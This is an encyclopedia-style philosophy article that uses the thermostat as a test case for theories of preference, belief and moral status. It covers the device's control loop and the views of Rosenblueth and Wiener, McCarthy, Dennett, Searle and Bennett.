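# The thermostat as a test case for theories of preference and moral status

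## What a thermostat does and the argument built on it

A thermostat senses temperature and switches heating or cooling on and off to keep the temperature near a chosen value, the set point. Cornelis Drebbel built one of the earliest on record in England around 1620 to regulate a chicken incubator. In the 1830s the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure designed the bimetallic version for textile mills, which needed steady warmth.

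Philosophers use the thermostat to test theories of preference and moral status. A thermostat acts to bring about one state of affairs rather than others, and according to several theories, that is roughly what wanting or preferring is. Yet hardly anyone believes that a thermostat prefers anything, and even fewer believe that people owe it consideration. If a theory implies otherwise, either the theory or common opinion about thermostats is mistaken.

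### The device

The sensor in an older household thermostat is a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. The strip is coiled, with one end fixed to a post and an electrical contact on the free end. As the air cools, the coil turns until this contact meets a fixed one and closes a circuit, which opens the heater's gas valve. As the air warms, the coil turns back and breaks the circuit. A lever rotates the post, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet, so the lever's position is the set point. A small magnet holds the contacts together for longer than the bending alone would, so the heater turns off at a higher temperature than it turns on. This difference, called the differential, keeps the heater from switching on and off rapidly.

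Hanover College's teaching slide *CST and the Themostat* labels the same loop in control theory terms. The reference input is 72 °F, the sensor reads 65 °F, a comparator registers the 7-degree gap, and the furnace comes on. An open window is the disturbance. In the bimetallic thermostat, the distance between two pieces of metal serves as the comparator, and no component does subtraction.

Some arithmetic shows how much this simple arrangement achieves. Take a set point of 20 °C, with the heater coming on at 19.5 and going off at 20.5, and let the room temperature T obey

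dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + h·u

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, k is the rate at which the room loses heat to the outdoors, and h is the rate at which the heater would warm a room that lost none. Let k = 0.1 per hour, T_out = 5 °C and h = 3 °C per hour.

The room drifts towards 5 °C with the heater off and towards T_out + h/k, which is 35 °C, with it on. The time it takes to go from one temperature to another is (1/k) × ln(d₁/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are its starting and final distances from the temperature it is drifting towards. Cooling from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C therefore takes 10 × ln(15.5/14.5) hours, or about 40 minutes. Warming back to 20.5 °C takes the same time, because 20 °C is halfway between 5 °C and 35 °C, so the heater runs half the time.

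Now someone opens a window. Heat escapes faster, so k rises. The table shows what happens in the room for several values of k, with the outdoor temperature still at 5 °C.

| Window | k (per hour) | Room drifts towards, heater on | Time to cool through the band | Time to warm through the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.10 | 35 °C | 40 min | 40 min |
| Ajar | 0.15 | 25 °C | 27 min | 80 min |
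| Half open | 0.20 | 20 °C | 20 min | never reaches 20.5 |
| Wide open | 0.30 | 15 °C | 13 min | never; the room sinks to 15 |

With the window ajar, the room stays inside the same one-degree band, but the heater runs three quarters of the time instead of half, so the occupants might notice only a higher gas bill. With the window wide open, the contacts stay closed and the room still gets cold. Severe weather has the same effect. Even with the window shut, the heater can lift the room at most 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature. It therefore never switches off when it is below −9.5 °C outside, cannot reach the set point below −10 °C, and cannot hold even the bottom of the band below −10.5 °C. The thermostat can only keep the contacts closed, whether the room is at 19 °C or 9 °C.

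Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, states that control systems control what they sense and oppose disturbances in doing so. A thermostat senses and regulates the temperature of its own coil, so it controls the room's temperature only while the two match. A lamp on the shelf below will warm the coil, keep the heater off and leave the room cold. Manufacturers make use of this by adding an anticipator, a fine wire that warms the coil slightly while the heater runs. The contacts then open early, so the heat still to come from the furnace does not push the room above the set temperature.

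Powers also noted that the user of an artificial control system sets its target, or reference value, from outside, whereas an organism's is set by internal processes. He was content to call that internal reference a purpose. He thought the two kinds of system resemble each other because engineers designed the machines to take over tasks that people had been doing, and had to study how people did them before they could copy it.

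### A ball in a bowl

Many things return to a resting state without this machinery. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. If returning to a state after a disturbance were enough to have a goal, the marble would have one.

Philosophers of biology have long faced this difficulty. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts how Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their plasticity (they can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points) and their persistence (they adjust internally to stay on course when disturbed). Nagel then added a third, "somewhat obscure" requirement, orthogonality, to exclude cases like the marble. On one common reading, it requires that no law of nature ties the value of one of the variables governing the system to the value of another.

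The marble senses nothing and returns using the energy the push gave it. In the thermostat, a departure from the set point bends a coil, which releases energy from a separate supply, the gas main. The room equation contains both kinds of process. Its first term, −k(T − T_out), works like the marble, because a room left alone settles at the outdoor temperature just as a marble settles at the bottom. The second term represents the heat from the heater. The room would not settle at twenty degrees with the heater left on or left off, and it stays near that temperature only because the coil keeps switching the heater on and off.

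"Negative feedback" has broader and narrower meanings. SERC's teaching page *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006) links it with stable equilibrium in general and illustrates stability with a ball in a bowl. In the narrower sense that suits this topic, sensing a deviation must trigger the action that reduces it, so the ball does not qualify.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, doubts that any condition of this engineering kind will distinguish things that have goals from things that don't. He starts with a pendulum, which returns to rest much as the marble does, and adds parts. He hangs it on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, suspends it from a balloon, and places beneath it an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The result is complicated and has its own power supply, but it is no more goal-directed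 than before. A goal-directed system loses its capacity when someone takes it apart, but this doesn't distinguish it from the marble, which loses its own when someone smashes the bowl. In Bedau's view, such systems are not goal-directed because their behaviour doesn't benefit anything. He counts a steam engine's governor as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau's waterfall pendulum example does not quite apply to the thermostat, because nothing in the pendulum senses the bob's position and turns the magnet on in response. If a photocell did this, the pendulum would be a control device. It would still be an open question whether it also had a goal, and Bedau would presumably say no unless someone stood to benefit. The thermostat is a harder test than the marble because a theory that requires a sensor and a switched supply of energy excludes marbles but not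 thermostats.

### Four terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it involves two items, whereas a desire has only one object. Someone can want the room at 20 °C, for example, without ranking that temperature against anything else.

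Whether desire or preference is more basic is open to dispute. The blog post *Desires and Preferences* (2007) leans towards desire. On that view, a desire for X has a weight, |X|, and someone prefers X to Y exactly when |X| is greater than |Y|. One awkward result is that circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) are impossible, not merely irrational, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

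A set point looks more like the object of a desire than like a ranking, because it picks out a single temperature. The switch is in the same position at 10 °C as at 15 °C, so it is not obvious that the thermostat ranks 15 °C above 10 °C. Most of the literature does not discuss this. If the thermostat wanted 20 °C at all, it would be natural to add that it preferred 20 °C to 15 °C, and the argument below works equally well with "want" or "prefer".

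The remaining two terms are moral. A welfare subject is an individual whose life can go better or worse. An individual has moral status, or moral standing, if it matters morally in its own right and for its own sake. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A rare painting may deserve great care, but only for the sake of the people who value it, so it has no moral status in this sense.

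### The argument

Let P be whatever property a theory takes to be enough for a preference. It might be, for instance, an internal state that disposes its bearer to bring some outcome about. The thermostat then produces three claims:

1. Anything that has P has a preference.
2. A thermostat has P.
3. A thermostat has no preferences.

Each claim is plausible by itself, at least to someone who finds the theory attractive. But the first two together imply that the third is false, so they cannot all be true.

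A theorist who gives up the first claim accepts that P is not enough and must add a further condition. The obvious candidate is complexity, but *Complexity is a cop-out*, an essay on this case, explains why that answer is incomplete. Calling the thermostat too simple may mean that complexity itself matters. In that case a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a trivial task in a roundabout way, would have a better claim than a plain one. Or it may mean that some specific property matters and only complex things have it. This reading is reasonable, but someone still has to name the property and give a reason for caring about it. It is not enough that every familiar case has the property. The essay imagines a man, Helmut, who has only ever met people with blue eyes and dismisses the first brown-eyed person he meets because of their eye color. Bedau's pendulum example supports a similar conclusion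 about goals.

A theorist can also keep the theory and deny the second claim by showing that P requires more than it seemed to. Mogensen describes an influential account on which a desire is a state that combines with an agent's beliefs to produce behaviour that tends to bring about the desired outcome. A thermostat without beliefs would have no desires of this kind, and the theory would need no amendment. But the curvature of the coil varies with the temperature and guides what the device does, so the theorist would then need an account of belief that gives a good reason to exclude the coil.

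Finally, one can deny the third claim and accept that the thermostat has a very minimal preference. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both defended views of this sort. The drawback is that the concept of preference then applies to many more things. Nagel worried that if goal-directedness extended to marbles and pendulums, it would cover nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. Including thermostats doesn't stretch the concept that far, since most physical processes contain no sensor or switch, but it does mean including the float valve in a toilet cistern.

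### Having a preference and mattering

*Complexity is a cop-out* opens by asking whether it would be wrong to leave the windows open in winter, given that this goes against the thermostat's "preference". Answering yes requires three claims beyond a description of how the coil works: that the thermostat has a preference, that satisfying or frustrating it is good or bad for the thermostat, and that what is good or bad for the thermostat counts morally. Anyone who finds that answer absurd can reject whichever claim looks weakest, but finding it absurd does not show which claim that is.

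The essay's writer leans towards the views that what matters is the satisfaction of preferences and that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, is an illusion. Someone who holds both views cannot dismiss the essay's question by saying that the thermostat feels nothing, as most people would.

Corporations show how something could have desires without mattering morally for its own sake. Mogensen notes that there are serious philosophical reasons to take talk of what a company wants literally, yet it seems incredible that a company has this kind of moral importance. He does not conclude that companies lack desires, but points out that hardly anyone who ties welfare to the fulfilment of desires counts every desire. Some count only desires for things wanted for their own sake, some only desires about the desirer's own life, and some only desires the person would have under ideal conditions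 of knowledge. So having desires does not by itself make something a welfare subject, even if welfare consists entirely of fulfilled desires. He also mentions the possibility that desires determine how well a life is going, while something else, such as the capacity to feel, determines whether there is a life that can go well or badly.

The last step can fail too, but in the other direction. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral status even if nothing is good or bad for it. Denying that a thermostat has welfare therefore does not quite settle whether it has moral status, although nobody is likely to argue that it is autonomous.

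### Why so simple a case

People who disagree about whether a fly or a crab has preferences may lack facts that further experiments could supply, since nobody has a complete account of how either animal works. A thermostat's workings are fully known. It has a coil, a magnet, two contacts and a valve, and the equation above predicts the room's temperature to the minute. Two people can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the device prefers 20 °C, so their disagreement must be about what a preference is. Similarly, further inspection of the coil could not settle whether it has some slight experience; only a theory of consciousness could.

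The thermostat's simplicity also limits what the case can prove. It can refute only claims that some property is sufficient for having preferences. If the thermostat has property P and no preferences, then P is not enough, but we can't tell from the case what else is required. The thermostat lacks nearly everything that a person or a fly has, including a body to keep alive, feelings, memory, and other goals that could compete with the first, and any of these might be the missing condition.

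## The view that a thermostat has beliefs and wants

Some scientists and philosophers have held that a thermostat has a goal, or even beliefs and a want, though of an extremely simple kind. They suspect that people who find this absurd think goals and beliefs require more than they do. The view grew out of wartime engineering, and its best-known form appeared in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind around 1980.

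### Purpose as negative feedback

Many scientists in the early twentieth century distrusted talk of purpose, because explaining an event by the goal it served seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to rescue the idea of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

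"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines an object's behaviour as any change in the object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Such behaviour doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one, because the error at each moment produces the correction.

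Many machines fail this test. A clock runs in an orderly way but works towards no final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but they can fire them at random, so the purpose is not part of how a gun works. A target-seeking torpedo passes the test, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not mention thermostats, but household heating fits its definition of purposeful behaviour, with one qualification. The paper classes an object's behaviour as passive if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with the wind. A thermostat only opens and closes a gas valve, so the thing with a purpose would have to be the thermostat and the furnace together.

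A medical comparison gave the proposal some empirical content. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, seem normal at rest. But when such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback misses its target in the same way, by overcorrecting each error. The essay suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. If that is right, the same account covers part of a deliberate human act and part of what a torpedo does. It doesn't cover the patient's choice to drink, though. The essay itself describes a voluntary action as beginning when someone selects a purpose, and nothing in a thermostat selects 20 °C.

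As early as 1917, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry contrasted the thermostat with a candle flame in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. The flame regains its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped, whereas a house with a furnace and a thermostat counteracts the cold while the cold persists. Perry thought it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good and an open window bad. But he preferred to reserve such words for adjustment that can itself be modified, since an automatic response occurs because of the stimulus and not because of the result. This is true of the thermostat, whose coil still closes the contacts in the cold when the furnace is disconnected and no heat will follow.

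Richard Taylor began by criticizing the definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a motionless object "behaves" on this account if other things move around it. This does little harm, since a motionless object supplies no energy and so does not qualify as having a purpose. His remark about "correlation" matters more. The 1943 essay does not define the word, and Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Almost any process that comes to an end leaves its object in a definite relation to something, so purposes become very easy to find. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A furnace warms the room, but it also burns gas, dries the air and adds to the gas bill, and it is unclear why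 the warmth should be the goal.

An observer can use feedback to identify a thermostat's target without referring to human wishes. When someone leaves a window ajar, the observer can see that the system burns more gas and holds the temperature steady. The same method shows that the system controls the temperature of the thermostat's coil, even when a lamp beneath the coil warms it and leaves the room cold. Whether a target identified this way should be called a purpose is a further question.

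In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They imagined a car pursuing a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a system of sensors and controls guided the car. Taylor had an answer because he tied purpose to belief and desire, including beliefs that nobody has consciously formed. Hans Jonas later made the related objection that cyberneticists confuse serving a purpose with having one. If Taylor was right, anyone who claims that machines have purposes must show that a machine can believe and want things.

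### McCarthy's three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy wanted to build programs that could reason about people and other machines, and such programs would need a workable notion of belief. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes whether ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

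An ascription can meet the first condition but barely meet the second. A thermostat is so simple that ascribing beliefs to it adds little to anyone's understanding. Ascribing beliefs to a large computer program can help considerably, even if we have the complete code, because the program's current state may be hard to observe and a simulation of it may run a billion times too slowly. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, that refuses to run someone's program. We might guess that the system believes the user has exhausted his quota or has just had his turn. A technician can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

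McCarthy doubted that anyone could write a general formula for reading a machine's beliefs off its physical state. He instead proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs at once. Let B(s, p) mean that, under a proposed assignment, the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. By his definition, the machine believes p in state s if B(s, p) holds under every reasonably good assignment. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers never prove that a solution is unique, but unless the message is very short, they almost never find two different solutions that both yield sensible text.

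His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heat as it is. The simplest assignment gives it three possible beliefs ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. The table compares the device with his criteria.

| What a good assignment of beliefs should show | The thermostat |
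|---|---|
| The machine believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs | It does no reasoning, and the three beliefs leave little to infer |
| Beliefs change for good reasons, such as new observations | The belief changes when the sensed temperature crosses a limit |
| Beliefs are consistent | It never believes the room both too hot and too cold |
| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | "Too cold" leads it to call for heat |
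| Its assertions match its beliefs | It sends only commands to the furnace |
| Beliefs about its own mind, where the behaviour calls for them | None |
| No more beliefs than the behaviour requires | Three |

The final criterion prevents us from ascribing beliefs to everything. A stone that neither changes nor acts gets none, because we can account for everything it does without them. Complexity doesn't determine whether a system qualifies. McCarthy remarks that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

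McCarthy also ascribes few beliefs to the thermostat. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather or whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to the language of the person describing it. He allows a slightly richer description for considering thermometer errors, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, so that a lamp under the coil would give it a false belief.

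McCarthy next imagines that someone has cut the wires to the furnace. He says the thermostat still knows that the room is too cold, because ascribing that knowledge to it may help someone trying to fix the system. He had recently had such a problem at home, where the upstairs was too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The system had no belief that its attempt had failed, and McCarthy thought a better system would have that belief and tell someone.

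He concedes that assigning beliefs to a simple thermostat is of "modest intellectual benefit", and that he does it partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy. But it does make the description more general, because the same three beliefs and one goal fit all thermostats, however they measure and represent temperature.

McCarthy's larger aim is to build theories of belief, knowledge and wanting in an easy setting and then apply them to people. A thermostat is an easy setting because the theorist can see exactly which physical state goes with which belief. The plan requires treating mental qualities separately, so that a machine can have beliefs without humour, love or beliefs about beliefs. McCarthy declines to argue with anyone who says that a machine must also do some further thing to have any mental qualities. This leaves a gap in his case, because a critic may think that a belief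 can exist only as part of a larger set of capacities, so a machine with only a fragment of that set believes nothing.

### The stance as a method of prediction

Daniel Dennett's argument in *True Believers* (1981) begins with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, someone works out its behaviour using its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, someone ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. When someone can't work from the design either, they can take the intentional stance. They treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act to further its goals.

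Dennett observes that predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires works on people nearly all the time. It also works on most other mammals, on clams, and on chess computers, which will not take a knight if doing so would lose them a rook. It works more modestly on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. He then makes the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is in the fullest sense a believer.

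Dennett raises the obvious objection to his own view. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, so if correct prediction is enough, anything can have beliefs and desires. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit.

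The thermostat does better than that, because someone who has never seen inside one can make several predictions by treating it as having beliefs and wants. They can expect the heater to run more on a colder night, to stop when someone turns the lever down, and to stay off in a cold room if a lamp warms the sensor. Some of these predictions could surprise a person who thought of the thermostat as an inert box. But the design stance yields them all as well, since they follow from knowing that the device is there to switch the heat on when its sensor reading falls below the setting. Dennett grants that the intentional reading of a thermostat is only a convenient crutch for people of limited mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can do without it.

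This could make belief depend on the observer, which Dennett considers intolerable. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised the problem by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, so that people were as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. Would people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other motions, including other people's, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Martians who failed to see that these motions were interchangeable would have missed a real pattern, and Dennett holds that only the intentional stance reveals it.

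This reply works better for the stockbroker than for the thermostat. Different thermostats are also interchangeable, as McCarthy's point about their shared beliefs shows, and someone who tracked only molecules would miss this. But an engineer can capture it by describing them all as temperature-operated switches, without mentioning beliefs. Dennett can still make his minimal claim that the intentional strategy works on the thermostat, and works better than on the lectern, though he has not shown that the thermostat contains a pattern visible only from the intentional stance. Anyone who accepts Jonathan Bennett's unity condition will think he needs to, because it requires talk of wants to group behaviour that no single mechanical rule groups.

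### What the thermostat's states are about

Dennett calls the thermostat about as "degenerate" an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. Going along with what he calls the gag, he first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. He then takes most of that back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its internal states support only something like "the A is too F, and if the A should be more F, do K", where the letters have no fixed meaning.

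The same control mechanism could do another job. If an engineer replaces the temperature sensor with a float and the gas valve with a water valve, the mechanism regulates the water level in a tank. With other attachments, it regulates the speed of a train. The state that meant "too cold" now means "too low" or "too slow", although the mechanism itself hasn't changed. So the state is about temperature only because of what somebody has connected the mechanism to, and it is about this particular boiler only because the mechanism is attached to it.

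Dennett then imagines adding to the device. He gives it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition requires more internal structure and gives the belief-like states more uses, since the device may now derive one state from several others and use it to derive still more.

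As the thermostat's connections multiply, its states become harder to reinterpret. An engineer cannot turn this enriched device into a tank regulator by swapping one sensor, because nothing in a tank corresponds to its states about shivering people, fuel prices and December. A simple thermostat moved to a tank carries on without registering the change, but the enriched one would detect its new surroundings and go into a different state. Eventually only one interpretation of the states is workable in practice, though Dennett insists that others are always possible in principle. At that point, he says, the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

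He places people at the far end of the same scale. Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except for some difference that nobody could detect, such as the chemical makeup of what its inhabitants call water. A person moved there in their sleep would never notice, just as the simple control mechanism cannot register whether it is regulating temperature or speed. Fooling a person would take nearly a whole duplicate world, while fooling a thermostat takes only one matching sensor reading. But which boiler a person's belief is about still depends on where that person actually is, as it does for the thermostat.

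Dennett concludes that no "magic moment" separates devices that represent the world around them from those that do not. The enriched device makes this persuasive, since it would be arbitrary to say that it gained beliefs when it was given an ear but not when it was given an eye. Yet the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that every device on the scale has beliefs. A newborn is not an adult, even though no particular day turns a child into an adult. To count the thermostat as a believer, Dennett needs his earlier claim that being a believer is nothing more than having behavior that can be successfully predicted from the intentional stance.

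### Mild realism

Dennett describes his position as a milder sort of realism about belief. He is a realist because, although people can choose whether to adopt the stance, they do not determine whether it would succeed. The realism is mild because he recognises no deeper fact behind that success. In his view, to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He suspects that human brains contain something like sentences in a code, but he treats this as a separate empirical hypothesis, and a person could have beliefs even if it were false.

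Dennett is therefore committed to saying that the thermostat's minimal beliefs are real, in the only sense he allows, and that some questions about them have no answer. McCarthy denies that the device has any opinion about whether the heat is on, whereas Dennett's generous first list includes the belief that the boiler is on or off. At 20 °C the heater may be running or not, depending on whether the room is warming or cooling. McCarthy's list accounts for the switching, because a thermostat that believes the room is OK leaves the heater alone. Dennett's list also distinguishes the heater being on from its being off, but it requires more beliefs. If both lists predict equally well, Dennett's mild realism implies that neither is the true one. A stronger realist would say that the thermostat either has the belief about the boiler or lacks it, regardless of what anyone can predict.

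McCarthy hoped to apply theories developed for simple machines to people. Dennett agrees that the principles for interpreting people and thermostats are the same, but thinks that understanding how a thermostat works inside gives very little insight into the inner organisation of a person.

### Searle's objection

John Searle attacked McCarthy's claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced his Chinese room argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that this fact is a counterexample to any theory that implies otherwise. He added that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and McCarthy's theory could not explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver, which is what people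 wanted a theory of mind to explain. Searle also noted that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and he saw nothing like this in a thermostat.

McCarthy and Dennett can answer the charge that their view puts minds everywhere. McCarthy's claim concerned machines that can solve problems, and he denies beliefs to stones and, more tentatively, to cars. Dennett excludes lecterns. Both can also distinguish a person from a thermostat by the number and variety of their beliefs, how tightly their surroundings fix what those beliefs are about, and whether they have beliefs about beliefs. The enriched thermostat is meant to spell out that difference. But Dennett's boundary is very generous. He notes that the strategy works a little even on lightning, which "wants" the best path to ground, and he thinks the task of separating real believers from things that are merely convenient to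 treat as believers is endless unless someone settles it by decree.

Defenders of the view can also deny Searle's starting point, that thermostats plainly lack beliefs. Theories sometimes overturn confident classifications, as biology did when it stopped counting whales as fish. But that reclassification explained a great deal about whales, whereas McCarthy concedes that talk of belief explains little about thermostats. His best answer is that the theory is useful for complicated systems, and that attributing beliefs to thermostats is a harmless consequence of applying it consistently. Searle could accept that the theory is useful and still deny that thermostats have beliefs. In his view, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes, and the convenience of talking this way doesn't mean the door knows anything.

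McCarthy's own condition of legitimacy gives Searle some further support. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a sweater, shut the window or complain, but if we hear the same about a thermostat, we can expect only that it will close a contact. The two statements don't seem to give the same information. McCarthy could reply that the sweater and the complaint depend on the woman's other beliefs and goals, and that this one belief, taken alone, contributes the same thing in both cases. That reply works only if a belief can be separated from other beliefs and goals, which is the assumption he declined to defend.

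Neither McCarthy nor Dennett was making a claim about moral status. McCarthy mentions rights once, well apart from the thermostat, when he says that people probably should not build machines to which rights might legitimately be ascribed, if that ever becomes possible. He evidently did not think that thermostats already qualified. In Dennett's essay, a desire is something people attribute to a system to predict what it will do next. He does not argue that the system is better off when it gets what it wants, which he would then have had to defend for lightning bolts as well.

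## The view that a goal must explain more than a switching rule

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considered himself an ally of Dennett and thought people could learn something from treating a thermostat as if it believed and wanted things, but he thought it was wrong to say that it does. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he restated an argument from his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*. Chemistry can explain an animal's movements, and its principles are deeper and apply more widely than explanations based on beliefs and wants, so Bennett asked why we shouldn't always prefer the chemical explanation.

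Bennett justifies talk of wants by saying that it sometimes groups events that chemistry would leave separate. Some people might instead say that chemistry leaves certain movements unexplained, but Bennett says nobody believes this today. Others might say that we often don't know the chemistry, which would make talk of wants a stopgap. A third answer is that we need no justification, because we may describe things however we like. Bennett thinks that much of what Dennett writes sounds like this third answer, and that it is what allows a thermostat to count as having wants.

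### The unity condition

Bennett holds that behaviour gives us no reason to mention wants if a single rule, linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, covers every episode. For example, an animal might wave its tentacles and bring them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food, so we could say that it wants food and thinks that waving will bring some, but a rule linking the chemical to the movement already covers every episode.

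Another animal gets food by running, climbing, swimming or digging, and it may smell its prey, see it or hear it. A physiologist could explain each episode, but the explanations would have little in common that didn't also apply to episodes unrelated to food. In each episode, the animal has evidence that it can do something to get food, and it moves in a way that is likely to get it. We can't describe these common features without mentioning food. According to Bennett's unity condition, we may ascribe wants only when they group episodes in this way and no single mechanical rule does.

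In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett makes the condition more exact. Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they are alike in themselves, and to one evidential kind if they are alike only in what they indicate. Outputs belong to one motor kind if they are the same sort of movement, and to one instrumental kind if they only tend to produce the same result. A rule that links a sensory kind to a motor kind takes precedence over any goal that covers the same episodes. The likeness must exist for the animal, not for us. We might see nothing in common between several situations except that some other animal is frightened, but if our subject detects the same smell in all of them, they form a single sensory kind.

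Grouping behaviour by goals makes different predictions possible. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) imagines a physiologist who knows almost exactly what state an animal's brain is in as a predator approaches. The physiologist can predict that the animal will move towards a tree and make climbing movements but, because of a small error, can't predict whether it will get a proper grip. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. Bennett thinks neither prediction is better, because they serve different interests.

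The thermostat fails the condition. Bennett's example keeps a room near 68 °F by closing its switch at 66 and opening it at 70. Saying that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 covers exactly the same events as saying that its switch closes and opens at those temperatures, so we can explain the switching without treating 68 as a goal. Bennett says that when two accounts cover the same events like this, the one that mentions wants is false, even if it is stimulating.

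He thinks ordinary judgement supports him. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue to catch a fly seems to be pursuing a goal. If we learned that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we might well say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

Bennett's account also explains why it is hard to say when a thermostat has made a mistake. He considers an animal that catches flies and sometimes snaps at windblown bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or correctly judged that something small and dark was there. If the animal also catches flies in other ways and otherwise ignores bark, we have reason to think that it wants flies and made a mistake. But when a lamp warms a thermostat's coil and the heater stays off, we could ascribe to the thermostat a false belief about the room or a true belief about the coil, and nothing else it does favours either reading.

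### A house controller with several means

A controller that can fire the boiler, open the blinds or shut the vents does not satisfy Bennett's condition just by having several means. If it does all three whenever the indoor sensor reads below 19.5 °C, one rule covers everything it does. If it does different things on different occasions, it must be responding to some difference between those occasions. Bennett remarks that an animal that responded to one simple stimulus with varied but always suitable movements "would be magic".

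The controller needs more cues, but adding a light sensor would not be enough to give it wants on Bennett's account, which rules out wants wherever one kind of stimulus is present on every relevant occasion. With the sensor, the controller could open the blinds when the room is cold and the sun is out, and fire the boiler when the room is cold and the sky is dark, but every episode would still include the same cold reading.

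A better candidate would follow these three rules:

- When the wind gauge jumps, shut the vents, even if the room hasn't cooled yet.
- When sun strikes the south wall on a frosty morning, open the blinds.
- When the indoor sensor falls below 19.5 °C, fire the boiler.

Wind, sunlight and indoor temperature are different kinds of input, and the three actions are different kinds of movement. The readings are alike only in being evidence that some action will help keep the house near 20 °C. We also have some grounds for saying that this controller makes a mistake if it leaves the boiler off because a lamp has warmed the indoor sensor. Its handling of wind and sun suggests that its target is the temperature of the house and not merely that of the sensor.

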